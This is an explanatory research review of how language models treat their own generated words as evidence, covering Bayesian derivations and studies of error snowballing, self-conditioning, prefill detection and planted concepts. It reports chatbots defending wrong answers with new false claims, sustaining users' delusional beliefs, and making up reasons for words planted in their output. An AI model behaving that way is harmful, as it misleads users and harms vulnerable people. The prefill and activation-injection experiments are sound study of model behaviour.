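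A model that conditions on its own word gives taco days a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 and burger days 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03, so it assigns tacos a probability of 75% and will probably repeat its answer. A model that treats "tacos" as an intervention gives taco days 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and burger days 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so it assigns tacos a probability of 25% and will probably withdraw its answer. The customer's doubt is the only evidence about the menu in this exchange, but the first model's own guess outweighs it.

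Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food AI says cheeseburgers and a customer corrects it to tacos. The AI agrees, but says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. They attribute this to the model treating its own sentences as evidence. The example isn't ideal, because "No, it's tacos" is so informative that a good Bayesian reader should accept the correction even if it had wrongly counted its own first sentence as evidence. An AI that goes back to cheeseburgers has some other defect as well, such as a poor grasp of which speaker to trust.

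The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the general argument and presents it as the explanation for the common complaint that sequence models don't understand the cause and effect of their actions. The derivation shows that a perfect predictor of text would make this error when used as an agent, but not how often real models make it ("Do language models build on their own mistakes?" reports the measurements).

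### When the facts come with the words

Language models could hardly write a coherent page without conditioning on their own words. Sampling a word and then conditioning on it is the right way to produce a whole document from P, because each document then appears with the probability P assigns it.

A model should treat its own words as evidence when somebody asks it to invent a record of the expert's box game. If the sampler picks "opened box 1", the model continues with "found the prize", which is correct because every genuine record ends that way. If the model treated its own words as interventions, half of its invented records would wrongly have the expert finding a frog.

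Statisticians have also studied this procedure as a method, which *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) calls predictive resampling. A program draws the next data point from its predictions, adds it to the data as if it were real, and repeats this indefinitely. If the predictions are properly Bayesian, then by a theorem of Joseph Doob, each run settles on a value of θ drawn at random from the beliefs held at the start.

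If a coin could have any bias, all equally likely, then after h heads in n tosses the predicted chance of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). When a program simulates tosses from this formula and counts them as real, the share of heads settles, perhaps at 83% in one run and 21% in the next. Over many runs, these final shares spread evenly between 0 and 100%, exactly as the original beliefs did, so together the runs accurately represent the program's uncertainty. Within any one run, however, the program becomes nearly certain of a bias although nobody has tossed a coin. That certainty is fine if the run describes an imaginary coin, but baseless if it is about a real one.

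The question is therefore whether the text creates the hidden facts or they exist independently of it. Inventing a document is like the version of the box game in which somebody places the prize after the choice. If a model writes that a fictional captain grew up in Lisbon, that becomes true in the story, and the rest of the story should be consistent with it, but writing the same about a user doesn't change where the user grew up. The same weights have to handle both cases, even though a story about a patient with chest pain and a reply to a real patient with chest pain may call for very similar words.

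A single sentence can require both treatments. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I'll be blunt: this is a sprained ankle." The words help to create a blunt character, so they are good evidence about how that character will speak in the next paragraph, but they are no evidence about the ankle. A model that ignored its own words entirely would lose the character's voice, while one that simply conditioned on them would become more confident of the sprain. The correct update has to separate the parts of θ that the model's words determine from the parts that they can only describe. Ortega and colleagues' formula allows for this in principle, because an intervention keeps every causal arrow from the action to its effects, but applying it requires knowing the direction of the arrows.

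### Does working something out count as evidence?

Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and they rely on what they have written. Ortega and Braun stated in 2010 that inference from one's own actions is logically inconsistent and leads to paradoxes. Taken literally, their claim would rule out learning anything from one's own notes.

An ideal reasoner learns nothing from its own words, because it sees at once everything that follows from what it has read. If it writes a step r after the history h, it draws r from π(r | h), which doesn't depend on θ once h is given. The factor for r is then the same under every hypothesis and cancels. Such a reasoner could write out its steps for a reader, but it could have answered immediately.

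A real model does a limited amount of computation for each token. It may have no reliable answer to 17 × 24 until it has written that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and added them to get 408. The hidden fact θ here is the product, which was fixed before the model wrote anything. The model's words depend on θ because the calculation usually leads to the true value, so they are legitimate evidence about it.

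How much a model's own words should count as evidence depends on how reliable the model is. Suppose the people who wrote its training text get multiplications right 99% of the time and the model gets them right 70% of the time. If the model treats its own result as if one of those people had written it, it will be 99% confident in a result that has a 70% chance of being right. It should keep the factor P(a | θ) but calculate it from its own error rate. A second calculation that gives the same result adds evidence if the model does it without looking at the first, but not if the model copies the first result. If wrong results are spread evenly over ten values, two independent results that match have about a 98% chance of being right.

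Sampling an answer should not make a model more confident in it. If the model's calculation gives 408 a probability of 60% and 418 a probability of 40%, and the sampler picks 418, the model should still assign 418 a probability of 40%. The text shows only the chosen number, but the internal state from which the model computed those odds remains available to its later predictions. The model could in principle use that state to preserve its uncertainty, but training only to predict text does little to encourage this, because human authors rarely choose their results at random.

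Most reasoning mixes calculations with claims that no calculation could establish. For example, a model might write, "The patient's temperature is 39 °C, which is 102.2 °F." The model may rely on the conversion because it did the calculation. If it made up the 39, writing the sentence adds no evidence for that temperature, even though the temperature looks as reliable as the conversion.

The post on behaviour cloning shows that problems can arise even when the model and the person it imitates have the same information. If using a calculator costs a small fee, a person who is good at mental arithmetic will seldom pay it. A model that imitates this person but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, and then trust its own sums as much as the person's. For a limited reasoner, the hidden information therefore includes the results of calculations that the person could do and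 the model can't.

An agent's own actions can also become evidence when it has lost the reasons for them. A man who finds himself carrying an umbrella may infer that he saw a forecast of rain this morning, even if he has forgotten it. The same can happen to a model when software shortens its context. Suppose a coding agent reads an error log and decides to restart a database, and the program around it then deletes the log but keeps the command. The command is now evidence of what the agent read in the log, and treating it as a pure intervention would discard that information. The rule that an agent learns nothing from its own actions assumes that the agent still has all the information it based them on. When it doesn't, the calculation should again include the factor P(a | θ), which now describes how this agent acts rather than how an expert would.

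### How informative do the observations have to be?

Ortega and colleagues concede that rich observations, which make imitation nearly safe, also bring the two predictions for the fourth word close together. They think this is true of many domains, but they expect large differences where observations are ambiguous or uninformative and the agent can't collect more.

If the bandit's best arm paid 99% of the time and the others 1%, one failed pull would cut the model's belief in an arm from 20% to 1.5% under conditioning and to about 0.3% under intervention. Either way, the model would try another arm. With the original payouts, the model also saw whether it was rewarded in every round, but it still went wrong because each result changed its belief less than its own choice did, which it took to be an expert's.

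The result thus depends on how strong the observations are compared with the authority that the model gives its own words. That authority comes from the people it imitates, so better experts make the error worse. Suppose that the expert pulls the best arm 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, with the original payouts. A model that conditions on its own pulls as if they were the expert's would then be 89% confident that an arm is the best after pulling it once and winning nothing. Text by careful and well-informed authors is good training material for most purposes, but a model that treats its own guesses as theirs will be slow to revise them.

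The timing of evidence also matters. If a user pastes in a full set of test results before asking for a diagnosis, the model has little left to guess. If the same results arrive after the model has named a disease, they must also overcome any weight the model gives to that diagnosis. An agent that correctly treated its own statements as interventions rather than evidence would reach the same belief about the patient in either order.

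### Following a rule in private

In *Scrutinizing the foundations* (*Synthese*, 2024), the philosopher Andreea Esanu connects self-delusion with a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that any course of action can be made to agree with some rule. Watching someone follow a rule therefore doesn't show which actions would break it. An apprentice who copies a famous chef's every movement may make a terrible dish and never notice, because the apprentice doesn't know how it should taste.

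Her main example is an expert who calls the firefighters whenever there is a fire, and the fire then goes out. An agent that has learned from this expert picks the action "call the firefighters" at random. Since the expert called only when there was a fire, the agent concludes that a fire is about to go out, and it keeps calling although nothing is burning. The false belief about the fire follows from the same arithmetic as in the box game. The endless calling also requires the agent to face the same hidden situation again and again, as in the bandit.

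Esanu also gives an example in which ChatGPT listed Wittgenstein as the author of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book by Saul Kripke. She suggests that the model knew ten suitable authors and had to supply an eleventh entry. On her account, the shared theme acts as a confounder, so the model links a real author to a title on the same subject. This may just be an ordinary prediction error, caused by a loose association between a name and a topic. The example would fit the theory better if the model sampled the author's name before the title. A scholar who writes an author's name in a bibliography already has a particular work in mind, so the model may treat the name it has sampled as evidence that such a work exists, and then have to produce a title.

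Wittgenstein argued that nobody can follow a rule privately, because thinking that one was following it would then be the same as following it. Esanu accepts this, so she denies that language models have a private language in the full sense. She proposes a weaker sense, in which a private language is one that departs systematically and increasingly from human language. She calls the tendency solipsistic, since the model mistakes its own actions for facts about the world. In her view, training on human feedback reduces the problem without removing its cause, because it doesn't teach the model to distinguish its actions from its observations.

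The comparison fits a single conversation, where a guess can become a premise with nothing outside the text to contradict it. But a conversation leaves the weights unchanged, so the claim that drift grows needs another mechanism. Esanu proposes retraining on the model's own output, which is a separate question ("What can a model learn from text written by earlier machines?"). She also says that the remedy, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, requires a recurrent network, which updates a running memory as it reads. But their report names transformers, the design behind today's language models, as a suitable alternative.

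Her strongest point is that standards of correctness have to come from outside the speaker. The bandit provides such a standard, since a wrong arm gives no reward three times out of four, and the model takes every failure into account. It still fails to learn, because it also treats each of its own pulls as evidence from a better-informed agent.

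## Do language models build on their own mistakes?

The player in the bandit game grows more certain of a wrong arm because it treats its own pulls as if an expert had made them. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with further false claims. When asked about the mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In most later experiments, researchers instead edit the transcript to choose which mistakes the model reads.

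### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A steady error rate of 1% per turn would have left 86% of runs free of mistakes by then. The error rate also rose as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the rise was not just the result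 of carrying one wrong total forward.

The rise could come from the length of the transcript or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Length alone lowered accuracy somewhat, even when the history was perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

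Self-conditioning differs from the mistake in the box game because here the model can see the dictionary and could work out every total. It may still come from the same probability calculation, where the hidden information is what sort of writer produced the text. The model in the running sum may treat its own mistakes as a careless writer's, just as the player in the box game treats its guess as an expert's. Suppose that one writer in a hundred is careless and gets half of all sums wrong, while the others get 2% wrong. After two wrong sums in a row, there is an 86% chance that the writer is careless and a 43% chance that the next sum will be wrong. A model that continues the text as this writer would will then make the mistakes itself. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe a drift toward a personality that makes errors.

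Qwen3 models that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier reply was wrong as when the earlier replies were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. It may also help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. Asking other models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect of earlier errors. Asking them to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checking filled up the context. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but it suits only tasks like this one, where the latest total contains everything the model needs.

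### One wrong number in a ledger

Serval (2026) followed this up in October with an even easier task, in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, received one record at a time and wrote a line about each, starting with the number of records so far. Over 20 runs of 400 steps, it never miscounted. Serval then raised the count in one of the model's own lines by ten, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

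A clerk who trusted the previous line would have made the same mistake, and Serval points out that the task itself asks the model to carry the number forward. In a more revealing experiment, Serval disturbed the count by putting irrelevant text before each message, and gave one exact reminder after the first mistake. In five of the 15 runs with a mistake, the count never became right again, so a true observation from outside had no visible effect against the model's own wrong number. In another five the count became right and then went wrong again, in four it became right and stayed right, and one run ended too soon to tell. The irrelevant text continued throughout, however, so it may have caused some of the relapses.

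### The same mistake from the user and from the assistant

If a model separated its actions from its observations, a wrong answer from the user would affect it differently from its own wrong answer, because the user may know something, while the model's earlier guess adds no information. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. It puts a wrong answer either in the user's message, as a suggestion, or in the assistant's earlier turns, where the user doesn't correct it. It also tests opinions this way, using the opposite of the model's usual view on 56 controversial claims.

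| Average over GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | In the user's message | In the assistant's earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, coding problems | 45% | 36% |
| Fall in accuracy, mathematical problems about shapes | 39% | 37% |
| Answers that switched sides, controversial claims | 18% | 28% |

Accuracy fell by about 40% in coding and 38% in mathematics, averaged over the two placements. The models gave some weight to the assistant's earlier answers. In mathematics, it made almost no difference whether the user or the assistant had given the wrong answer. In coding, the user's suggestion lowered accuracy more, as one would expect from a model that distinguishes between the two sources, even though the user's wrong solution appeared once and the assistant's appeared in five turns. But the user's suggestion was also in the latest message, and a model may simply give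 more weight to that message.

For opinions, the result was reversed, and the assistant's supposed earlier view moved the models more than the user's did. Without any inserted view, they departed from their usual side less than 5% of the time. Following its own earlier words is also easiest to defend when a model is giving an opinion, for reasons that don't apply to a sum. Whether employers should be allowed to track their staff is not a fact that the model could have got wrong by guessing, and taking a side helps to create the character who answers next, as with the blunt chatbot and its sprained ankle.

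Repetition gives clearer evidence of a problem. Nam and colleagues showed three small open models the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question one to five times. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 42% after one wrong answer and by between 24% and 62% after five. Merely repeating an answer adds no new information, whoever wrote it. The models' answers also became less varied. Over 50 attempts per question, the entropy of Gemma 2 9B's answers was 0.86 bits with no inserted answer, 0.20 after five and zero after ten, when it gave the same answer every time. The bandit player becomes more certain in the same way.

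When the small models answered wrongly, they differed in whose mistake they were more likely to repeat. Of Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers on a test of graduate-level science, 89% matched the inserted mistake when a user had suggested it and 58% when it had appeared in two assistant turns. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 47% and 87%.

### Training with inserted errors

Nam and colleagues also tried to reduce this problem with reinforcement learning. They trained models on questions with known answers and put wrong answers into the prompts, so that a model earned its reward only by ignoring them. Compared with the same training without inserted errors, this raised accuracy by 43% on tests with mistakes in the assistant's turns, and by 60% on tests with mistakes in the user's message. The gains varied between models. With three earlier mistakes in the context, Gemma 2 2B rose from 4% to 34% on the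 graduate-level science questions, where guessing would get 25%, while Qwen3-4B rose only from 16% to 18%.

This training rewards a model for ignoring a wrong answer wherever it appears, so it need not teach the model which words are its own. Nam and colleagues add that it did not reliably help models correct their own earlier mistakes over several real attempts. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) had already reported this problem with supervised training. They inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. Performance hardly improved even on simple tasks, and models that caught their own errors often repeated them. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to the difference between artificial errors and a model's own.

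### Mistakes the models made themselves

That difference also limits what the editing experiments can show about self-delusion, which concerns words the model has sampled. Nam and colleagues chose the wrong options in their multiple-choice tests at random, so many were answers the model would seldom have given. Their coding tests came closer to the model's own errors, because they chose problems it had already failed and inserted its most common mistake. Whether models can notice inserted text is a separate question ("Can a model tell its own words from words put in its place?"), which three studies avoid by using text that models actually produced.

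*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares neighbouring claims in models' unedited answers. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest model, the ratio was 2.85. Part of this pattern arises because some topics are hard throughout. When the comparison included only answers that contained both kinds of claim, the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71. Difficult facts may still appear next to each other within an answer, so even the lower ratios probably overstate how much one false claim causes the next. Larger models could also have higher ratios and still make fewer false claims overall.

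Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions and revealed them to models piece by piece. In one example, a simulated user asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight. The user says only in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers straight away has to make up the missing numbers. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the 15 models tested performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. They did 95% as well as with the original when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

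Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on their earlier wrong answers. This is close to self-delusion, since what the user wants is hidden from the model and the early answer is a guess about it. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the information as a list in one message and 59.1 when it received the pieces in separate turns. In a variant where a last message repeated every piece, it scored 76.6. The model then had everything in the list, so the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, including its own premature answers.

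The two reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest. Reasoning had protected models in the running sum because they could recalculate from facts in their context, but in this study those facts were missing when a model first answered, and reasoning couldn't supply them. Laban and colleagues add that the reasoning models' replies were about a third longer, and that longer replies contain more assumptions, which a model may later confuse with the user's requirements.

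Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation, that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user intends. Both explanations can be true, because a misunderstanding in the first turn does lasting damage only if something preserves it. The loss in performance doesn't seem inevitable. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to respond to instructions spread over several turns the way they respond to a single complete message. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

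The longest conversations come from people whom chatbots may have harmed. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had developed delusional beliefs while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much a message endorsing a delusion raised the odds of another, and how quickly that effect faded.

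A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect lost half its strength in less than half a chatbot turn. The effect of the chatbot's own messages took 2.5 of its turns to halve, and it built up when those messages came close together. On average, the chatbots' earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that their next message would endorse a delusion, while the users' messages raised those odds by about a quarter. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start a delusion and chatbots keep it going.

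Nobody could ethically run this as an experiment, so the estimates rest on the order of the messages. A chatbot that helps someone write a long document about its supposed sentience will keep endorsing the idea because the topic stays the same, whether or not its earlier words influence it. The 19 people had also volunteered their logs to a study of harm, so they are not typical users. Some of the conversations seem to have begun as role-play or fiction, where a chatbot is right to stay consistent with what it has written, but that consistency does harm once the user has come to believe the story.

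### Copying, strange contexts and deference

A model may repeat a mistake without taking it as evidence of anything. Language models are very good at continuing patterns, including repeated wrong answers. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20% across 11 models, and that the new attempts contained structurally similar errors. The effect remained when the models received outside feedback, and even when they had successfully checked the attempts themselves. False belief is a poor explanation for a model imitating an attempt it has correctly identified as wrong. Nam and colleagues found that models copy correct work too. On three of five problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts after five turns that contained a correct program. Without the example, it had written 13, 3 and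 27 different programs for those problems.

But simple copying can't explain everything. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), Armstrong put a one-word answer in the model's turn and measured how it changed the answer to a different question about the same subject. For example, after a "yes" or "no" to "Is chess a sport?", the model had to say whether chess is physically demanding. The first answer shifted the second in all 22 open models, and for some questions a "yes" made another "yes" less likely, so the models were not just repeating a word. Armstrong also found that removing a single direction from each model's internal activity left at most 17% of the effect.

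This result may not be a mistake by the models. In the main prompt, Armstrong asked them to answer as a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey, and a person who calls chess a sport may well be more likely to call it physically demanding. Copying and inference about the author are also hard to tell apart from the output alone, since someone who infers that the author is careless will write the same wrong sums as someone who continues a pattern of carelessness.

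A second possibility is that edited transcripts are unusual, and models may do worse on any unusual text. People seldom write conversations in which an assistant gets half of its sums wrong and nobody objects. Serval's results support this explanation, because irrelevant text alone made the model miscount in all 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues' clean histories control for length but not for unusualness. However, unusual text should cause mistakes of every kind. In the graduate-level science test, which has three wrong options per question, random mistakes would match the inserted wrong answer a third of the time. After ten repetitions, between 75% and 99% of the small models' wrong choices matched it.

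Deference to the user probably explains part of the harm when the user suggests the wrong answer. It explains much less when the wrong answer appears in the assistant's turns, although a model might take a user's silence for agreement. In the running-sum task, the user sends only words from the dictionary, so there is no user opinion to defer to.

Copying therefore accounts for much of the repetition, and these experiments can't show how much self-delusion adds to it. Most of them use questions that the model could answer from its context or training, whereas the derivation by Ortega and colleagues concerns facts that the model has no way of knowing. A better test would let a model guess such a fact, then compare its later confidence with its confidence after a user offers the same guess in the same words. The study by Laban and colleagues comes closest to this, and its models did build on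 their guesses.

### Long tasks in late 2026

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on three standard tests. They estimated that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that such judgements are subjective. Yet the tasks that agents can finish have been getting longer. Sinha and colleagues cite 2025 measurements by the evaluation group METR, which judges the length of a software task by the time a person needs to complete it. The length of task that the best models could complete half of the time was doubling every seven months. In a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

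A formula from Sinha and colleagues shows how much a long task demands. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it has an even chance of completing

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. Suppose that a long task takes 2,000 steps. The model could then afford only about one mistake in 2,900 steps, and even fewer if each mistake made the next more likely. It is more plausible that current agents make mistakes more often than this and repair them. Even a mistake in the middle of a model's reasoning need not be fatal. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error into reasoning that had led to a right answer and had the model continue. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases. It corrected the error in 26.9%, and in the remaining 45.3% it reached the right answer without mentioning it.

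The growth in task length therefore suggests that, in the best agents, the tendency to build on mistakes is either weak or easy to overcome during long technical work. An agent that writes faulty code can run it and read the error message. Ortega and colleagues expected little harm when observations are this informative. Long technical tasks are much weaker evidence about a conversation in which the model guesses what a user meant and nothing in the next ten messages contradicts the guess.

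## Can a model tell its own words from words put in its place?

When a model guesses at a hidden fact, it can avoid counting the guess as evidence only if something marks the guess as its own. The tokens don't carry such a mark, and role labels can be wrong. For example, a prefill is labeled as the model's words even though someone else wrote it.

The model's internal state doesn't record who chose a token either. A transformer computes its state at each position from the tokens up to that point, so the state is the same whether the sampler drew the last token or a caller typed it. In the canteen example, "tacos" is good evidence about lunch if a caller who has read the menu typed it into the model's turn, but not if the model drew it at random. Without a reliable label, no later calculation can distinguish the two cases.

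A model can still judge how likely it was to have written a passage. Suppose the passage is equally likely to have come from the model or from one other writer, and the model gives each token on average 1.2 times the probability that the other writer would. The odds that the model wrote it are then 1.2 to 1 after one token and about 38 to 1 after twenty. The model can therefore identify the author of a long passage, but seldom that of a one-word answer.

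### Confidence on its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, meaning how widely the predictions were spread, while the models read different texts. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, read its own chat replies, the median entropy was 0.02 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). On ordinary web text it was 1.74 nats, about the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens.

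The texts in that comparison differed in format and subject as well as authorship. G. and Lindsey therefore had Llama read its own answers and those of four other chat models to the same 20 prompts. They presented the answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without any chat markers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own text, so the result can't be explained just by Llama writing more predictable text.

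Llama's base model showed no such gap on the same answers, but it hadn't written them, so this doesn't show how a base model processes its own text. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model allows a fairer comparison because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. G. and Lindsey gave each copy its own text and text by other models to read.

| Copy of OLMo-3 | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without markers |
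|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
| After preference optimisation | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Slightly lower still | Lower still, with the larger change here |

The gap also grew with model size, from essentially zero at about two billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

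The gap appears surprisingly early in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and this form of preference optimisation use text that developers collected beforehand, so a model evidently doesn't need to practise on its own output to gain some ability to recognise it. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on the Assistant's answers makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so the text it writes there contains fewer surprising tokens, and reading unsurprising tokens makes it more confident still.

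### Surprise at incoming tokens

The surprise of a token is its log-loss, the penalty used in pre-training, and entropy is the average surprise expected for tokens sampled from the model. After "So long and thanks for", that average is 1.21 nats. A writer who favours "that", which has a surprise of 2.53 nats, will have a higher average, so surprise is a usable clue to authorship.

G. and Lindsey tested whether models react to this clue. They took a fixed context, added one token from a chosen rank in the model's predictions, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. With S for the token's surprise, H for the entropy before it and H′ for the entropy after it, the results roughly fitted a line:

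(H′ − H)/H ≈ a (S − H)/H + β.

The fraction on the right is about 1.1 for "that" and −0.3 for "all". The slope a was similar for the base model on web text and for the post-trained model on both web text and chats, so the base model already becomes less certain after a surprising token. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chats, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Position may explain part of this difference, since the chat measurements all began at the first word of a reply, which often determines much of what follows.

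They also found patterns of activity inside Llama that track surprise. Pushing the activity toward the high-surprise pattern raised the entropy of the output, and pushing the other way lowered it, so surprise is at least part of the cause. Patterns that track entropy itself were also easy to find, but pushing along them had little effect. These patterns differed sharply depending on whether the assistant's turns came from Llama or from a small Qwen model, even though the chat format was the same.

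### Editing the model's memory of the question

A post-trained model also seems to settle on a subject before it writes its first word. G. and Lindsey collected 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The post-trained model chose from far fewer subjects than the base model did. G. and Lindsey then supplied the start of an answer, such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when these words followed the open request than when they followed a request to describe haggis. The base model's entropy was lower after the open request, perhaps because the supplied words narrowed a choice that the model had not yet made.

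G. and Lindsey studied what Llama reports about prefills by instructing it to answer a question and then say whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. As a transformer processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to process later tokens. G. and Lindsey changed Llama's report by replacing the keys and values for the user's question and leaving those for the answer unchanged.

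In one version, Llama chose a food freely and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers swapped in the stored results from a request about haggis, it falsely reported a prefill. For each of the eight subjects, they found a moment at which this swap worked. In the reverse version, they prefilled text about haggis after the open request. For the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Swapping in the stored results from the matching request cut this to 0.16 for one subject and below 0.01 for the others.

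The swap worked even after Llama had finished its answer, so the model evidently makes the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. G. and Lindsey also split the swap's effect into the part along the surprise and entropy patterns and the remainder. The remainder reproduced the whole effect, while the surprise and entropy part alone left the verdict unchanged. Llama's report about a prefill therefore doesn't come from the signal that changes its confidence.

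G. and Lindsey interpret the stored results as the model's intention, but the swap alone can't distinguish a remembered plan from a check that the answer suits the question. The results stored for "Describe haggis" also contain the request, and an answer about pizza doesn't fit that request, whoever wrote it. The unedited runs are better evidence for something like a plan, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food" and Llama still reported the prefill.

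### Simulation or enaction

G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulation, in which a model predicts a character it has no stake in, to what they call enaction. An enacting model would recognise that its outputs are actions and will become its own later inputs. They expected such a model to recognise its own text, concentrate its predictions so that sampling adds less noise, and plan what it will write, and they found signs of all three.

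They list substantial limits. Some experiments used only Llama, all the models were well behind the best available, and the prompts were simple. They did not test tool loops, where a model's own text alternates with files and search results. They also don't know how a model identifies whose text it is reading, or how surprise changes its confidence. The cascade they suggest would explain much of the entropy gap even if the model had no understanding of action, so "enaction" is still more a hypothesis than a finding.

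Lower entropy on its own text shows that a model recognises the text in some way, but not that it discounts the text as evidence. Self-delusion would also lower entropy, since the deluded player in the box game is certain of the prize, while a player who treats the choice as an intervention still has one bit of uncertainty. Lower entropy isn't evidence of self-delusion either, because a model that can predict its own next words may be no more certain of the facts.

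### A word planted in earlier activity

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes an experiment that kept the question the same but altered the model's internal activity. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that word, the models typically replied that it was an accident.

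Lindsey then repeated this after adding the pattern of activity that represents "bread" while Claude Opus 4.1 was reading the sentence. The model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and planted an unrelated word as a control. Planting the matching concept after the forced answer did not have the same effect. Whether the model accepts the word thus depends on its state before the word appeared. The model may have looked up an earlier intention, or it may have used the altered state to work out anew what it would have said.

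A model that can be wrong about its own past in this way can't dependably tell which words it wrote, and Lindsey calls the capacity highly unreliable. Other Claude models showed the effect too, but less strongly than Opus 4 and 4.1.

Much of the criticism concerns a companion experiment, in which Lindsey planted a concept and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition that planted nothing in the model's activity but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models that had passed a version of the original test often reported this as an injected thought, and could not tell the two kinds of interference apart even when the choices included both. They may therefore have noticed only that something was odd.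 *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that results in open models depended heavily on the prompt, though some evidence of introspection survived its controls. The objection is weaker against the experiment with "bread", because planting an unrelated word is just as odd as planting the right one.

Noticing a planted concept and recognising one's own text also seem to arise at different stages of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of OLMo-3.1, a close relative of the model in the table above. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned copy often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and did not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. After preference optimisation, false reports fell to about zero and the model still detected a moderate share of the real injections.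 The entropy gap had appeared one stage earlier, after supervised fine-tuning.

### How often do models notice a prefill?

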